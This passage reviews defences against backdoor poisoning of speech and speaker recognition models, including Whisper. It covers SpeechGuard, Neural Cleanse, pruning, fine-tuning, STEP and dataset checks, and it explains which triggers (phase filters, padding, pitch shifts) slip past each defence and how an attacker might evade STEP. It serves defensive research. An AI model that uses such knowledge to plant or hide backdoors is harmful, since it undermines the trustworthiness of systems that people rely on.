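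Xin and Lv set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of clean clips from Speech Commands. On a convolutional network, it missed at most 1.5% of triggered clips. On an LSTM with attention, it missed 2.90% of clips with random noise, 9.95% with a 6 kHz pulse and 16.10% with environmental noise. When they let the test wrongly flag 5% of clean clips, it missed 6.50% of those with environmental noise. People can easily hear the 6 kHz pulse, although Xin and Lv describe it as ultrasonic.

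To clean the suspicious clips, a second neural network predicts where in the spectrogram the speech has more energy than the trigger. It produces a grid with a 1 in those places and a 0 everywhere else, and multiplying the spectrogram by this grid removes the parts marked 0. On two datasets, this reduced the attack success rate from at least 97.95% to at most 9.38%.

Removing the trigger also removes some speech. After cleaning, the model recognised 94% to 95% of Speech Commands clips that had contained the pulse, but only 61% of those that had contained random noise, because noise covers the same frequencies as speech. Clips without a trigger lose speech in the same way if they are flagged by mistake.

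The second network also needs triggered clips paired with clean counterparts. Xin and Lv say the counterpart typically has the same label. But a real defender wouldn't have the original recording, and another clip of the same word wouldn't match the triggered one moment by moment.

SpeechGuard is unsuited to most triggers that listeners accept as natural. A pitch shift or a converted voice leaves no separate sound to blank out. SpeechGuard also reuses the phase of the suspicious recording when it converts the spectrogram back into sound, so it doesn't remove a phase trigger.

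Wen and colleagues describe two more audio defences. One repairs the model with clean samples and uses speech-enhancement software to clean up poisoned ones. The other trains a small checking model on each smart device to find suspicious recordings, then cancels the features that seem to come from a trigger. They stress that a defence must also leave clean recordings unaffected, which makes the problem much harder.

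### Looking for the backdoor inside the model

Neural Cleanse, a method from image recognition, looks for a backdoor without needing a triggered recording. For each label y, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to every input. It minimises

L(f((1 − m) × x + m × Δ), y) + λ|m|

summed over clean inputs x. The pattern Δ is what the software inserts, m controls where and how strongly it does so, and λ penalises large changes. A label with a backdoor should need an unusually small change, because a copy of the trigger is enough.

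This formula works only if the same pattern triggers the backdoor in every input, as a beep or a sticker does. GDBACK's filter changes each recording differently, so no single pattern can reproduce its effect. When Xiong and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, the target speaker had an anomaly index of 1.71, below the usual threshold of 2, and several non-target speakers scored about as high or higher.

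Even a score slightly above 2 would have been weak evidence of a backdoor. The index measures how far a label's result is from the median, in units similar to standard deviations. If the results for 250 speakers not targeted by a backdoor followed a bell curve, about six would, by chance, need a change small enough to score above 2.

### Pruning and retraining

Pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean recordings, on the assumption that the backdoor uses neurons the model barely needs for its normal task. Cai and colleagues found that pruning reduced the success of their PBSM and converted-voice triggers by almost as much as it reduced accuracy on clean clips. They explain that both triggers change the whole recording in a complex way, so the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary speech recognition. Pruning had a similar result against GDBACK.

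That explanation can't apply to PaddingBack, which adds only a short silence and leaves the speech alone. Ye and colleagues had to prune more than 90% of the neurons in the last layer before the attack weakened much, and by then accuracy had also fallen considerably. Even when the trigger is brief and simple, the backdoor may share neurons with normal recognition, at least in the last layer.

Fine-tuning continues training on clean recordings to try to make the model forget the backdoor. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 with 10% of the clean training data. Both of their attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning and still succeeded more than 45% of the time afterward. They call the attacks largely resistant, although fine-tuning roughly halved the success rate. Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned ECAPA-TDNN for 50 epochs (passes through the data) with 5% of the clean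 data, and GDBACK's success rate hardly changed.

Clean recordings don't contain the trigger, so training on them never corrects the model's response to it. The response weakens only if other adjustments happen to disturb it. This may be why the results differ so much between attacks and probably also depend on settings such as the learning rate.

Fine-tuning on clean data almost completely removed the voice backdoor of Krčo and colleagues from Whisper. A likely reason is that the trigger is an ordinary voice, similar in many ways to the voices in the clean data, so learning to transcribe those voices correctly also changes how the model responds to the trigger. In addition, the attackers had added the backdoor by fine-tuning a model that already worked well, and more clean training may have returned it to its earlier behavior. Voice anonymisation, which disguises the speaker before the audio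 reaches the model, made the backdoor activate less often, but an attacker who prepared for it could get around it.

### STEP

Wang and colleagues published STEP in March 2026. It uses software to alter a recording and tests whether the model's answer changes. From the model, it needs only the final answer, such as a word or a speaker's name, not confidence scores, internal values or training data. The defender also needs a set of clean recordings to learn how the model normally responds.

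STEP first notes the model's answer to the unaltered recording, then makes 11 distorted copies that should keep the words and the voice recognisable. The distortions include noise, echoes, echo removal, low-pass filtering, resampling and changes of speed. For each copy, STEP records a 1 if the answer changes and a 0 if it doesn't. The answer for a clean recording should mostly stay the same. If the recording contains a fragile trigger, the distortion may stop it working, and the answer then goes back to the true speaker. This can happen to the room-echo trigger described earlier when the echoes change.

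STEP also mixes the recording x with other speech:

x̃ = α × x + (1 − α) × x_rand

It uses three values of α, with five random recordings for each, and calculates how often the answer changes at each value. This time, the answer for a clean recording should often change because a second person is talking. A beep can still trigger the backdoor over the second voice, so an answer that stays the same is suspicious.

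This gives two profiles, one with 11 values and one with three. A separate anomaly detector for each profile, trained only on clean recordings, scores how unusual it is. The final score is

s = (1 − β) × s_distortion + β × s_mixing

The weight β gives more influence to whichever score varies less on clean recordings. If the distortion score's variance is four times the mixing score's, β is 0.8. STEP flags the recording if s exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets using clean recordings.

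Wang and colleagues tested STEP on an x-vector recogniser with 251 speakers. The next table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where STEP misses the same share of triggered recordings as it wrongly flags of clean ones. It also gives the chance that STEP scores a random triggered recording higher than a random clean one. A chance of 50% is no better than guessing.

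| Trigger | STEP: correct ranking | STEP: equal error rate | STRIP: equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady tone | 99.97% | 0.51% | 0.77% |
| Environmental sound | 99.85% | 0.31% | 0.12% |
| "Ultrasonic" tone | 100.00% | 0.06% | 0.52% |
| PBSM | 97.34% | 8.47% | 14.51% |
| Guitar effects | 94.96% | 8.13% | 18.97% |
| Room echoes | 95.67% | 7.53% | 30.19% |
| Emotion | 97.65% | 6.78% | 29.67% |
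| Average | 97.92% | 4.54% | 13.54% |

STEP detected more than 90% of the triggered recordings of each type, including PBSM and room echoes, which listeners rarely found suspicious in the tests described earlier. Those tests used different recordings, though.

Within that average, the equal error rate is below 1% for each of the three added sounds but averages 7.7% for the four changes to the speech. As in the tests by Yao and colleagues, the "ultrasonic" tone may have been audible, because the recordings used a 16 kHz sampling rate.

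STEP needs both halves. With mixing alone, the equal error rate was 45.30% for emotion and 43.91% for room echoes, close to guessing. Distortion alone lowered those rates to 6.60% and 6.56%, slightly better than with both halves, but the rate for the steady tone rose to 17.47%.

Changing only the network or only the task made little difference. When Wang and colleagues changed both, the average equal error rate rose to 10.6% for convolutional networks that recognise commands and 11.7% for recurrent ones. The average rate was 1.2% against the single-frequency tones that Zhai and colleagues used in a speaker verification system.

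### False alarms and untested triggers

An equal error rate of 4.54% would produce many false alarms in a busy system. If the system received 10,000 recordings a day and ten of them contained a trigger, STEP would catch nine or ten of these but also flag about 450 clean recordings, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more triggers. The published results don't give the share of triggers missed at a fixed low false-alarm rate, which an operator would need to know.

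Wang and colleagues also played triggered clips through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and recorded them on three phones. STEP detected every clip that activated the backdoor. But all 180 recordings contained a trigger, so the test could not measure false alarms. Echoes and room noise might also make clean recordings look unusual.

The attackers in these tests poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than the 1% to 5% typical of the attacks described earlier. A backdoor planted with fewer poisoned samples may respond differently to noise and mixing, so STEP's error rates could differ.

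Wang and colleagues did not test phase, padding or speed triggers. Added noise would fill PaddingBack's silence, so that trigger should appear fragile. GDBACK is harder to predict, because noise and echoes reduced its success less than they reduced the recogniser's normal accuracy. STEP's mixing test might still catch it. When another voice was mixed in 5 dB below the speech (an α of about 0.64 for equally loud recordings), the attack succeeded 88.2% of the time, while the recogniser's accuracy on speech without the trigger was only 49.2%. The recogniser would therefore keep its answer more often for recordings with the trigger than for those without it.

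A speed trigger creates a different problem for STEP, which changes the speed of every recording it tests. A slowed copy of a clean recording might activate the backdoor. Clean recordings would then look fragile too, making triggered ones harder to distinguish.

An attacker who knows about STEP could design a trigger to evade it. Wang and colleagues argue that this is difficult because a trigger that survives distortion is likely to dominate when STEP mixes in other speech, which would expose it. They leave such attacks to future research.

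### Why image defences often fail on sound

Wang and colleagues compared STEP with three more defences from image recognition. One of these, SCALE-UP, changes the strength of the input and flags recordings for which the system's answer stays the same. Many audio systems adjust every recording to the same level, which cancels the change, and on these SCALE-UP performed no better than guessing. On the speaker verification system, which had no such adjustment, it ranked triggered recordings above clean ones more than 98% of the time.

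NEO replaces random 100-millisecond stretches of a recording with noise. Wang and colleagues attribute its failure to triggers that affect the whole recording, which replacing a short stretch can't remove. This can't fully explain the failure, because NEO also did no better than guessing on the environmental sound, which they describe as a localised trigger. NEO tried only ten stretches per recording, so it may have missed the sound or covered too little of it.

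Wang and colleagues describe TeCo as flagging answers that stay the same under distortion, but it ranked room-echo recordings above clean ones only 4.77% of the time, far worse than guessing. If that description is right, triggered recordings must have been less stable than clean ones. That supports the idea behind STEP's distortion half, but it doesn't fit the paper's own explanation that the distortions disrupted clean speech more than the triggers.

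Most claims that an audio trigger resists defences come from the people who designed it, and they test it using methods borrowed from images. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that most image defences can't be applied directly to audio. Designers also have little reason to adapt a defence until it works, so the failure of an untuned defence doesn't show how a carefully adapted one would perform.

The same caution applies to the defenders, who chose the attacks and made their own versions of them. For example, Wang and colleagues describe the guitar-effects trigger as convolution with a music jingle, but its inventors didn't make it that way. Independent tests on the original attackers' recordings would be more convincing.

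### What a dataset holder can check

Someone who has the training data can look for signs of poisoning without knowing anything about the trigger. The most reliable check is to compare each file with a trusted original using a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file, audible or not, will almost certainly change the checksum. The comparison requires a record of where each file came from and an original that the attacker never touched. It fails if the attacker contributed the recording, because the checksums will match.

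When the labels are false, the dataset holder can look for recordings that don't match their labels. Cai and colleagues accept that users could expose their main attacks this way. For keywords, the holder can transcribe the recordings with a program from another source and compare the results with the labels. Natural-sounding triggers make this easier because the words stay clear.

For speaker recognition, counting the files in each speaker's folder may be enough to detect poisoning, because relabelled recordings can make the target's folder many times larger than the others. An attacker could avoid detection by poisoning fewer recordings or choosing a dataset whose folders already vary widely in size.

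Clean-label attacks pass these label checks, but they can leave a pattern across the target class. When PBSM uses correct labels, for example, most of the target word's clips have a raised pitch. Each Speech Commands file name identifies the speaker, so a program could check whether the same people speak at a higher pitch when they say "left" than when they say other words.

Detecting phase triggers requires measurements that ordinary spectrograms leave out. Xiong and colleagues suggest that future defences look for unusual group delays and test how a model responds when software reverses possible phase changes. A single recording may not be enough to identify an unusual delay, because the natural timing of each sound is unknown. With a whole folder of recordings, a program could check whether sound near 4 kHz consistently starts about 12 milliseconds after sound at neighbouring frequencies.

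For the second approach, a defender could apply reverse filters at many frequencies and check whether the model's answer changes. The reverse filters might not need to match the trigger exactly. Reversing six of GDBACK's ten filter sections would leave four, and with four sections the attack succeeded only 16.6% of the time. Xiong and colleagues propose both approaches but did not test them.
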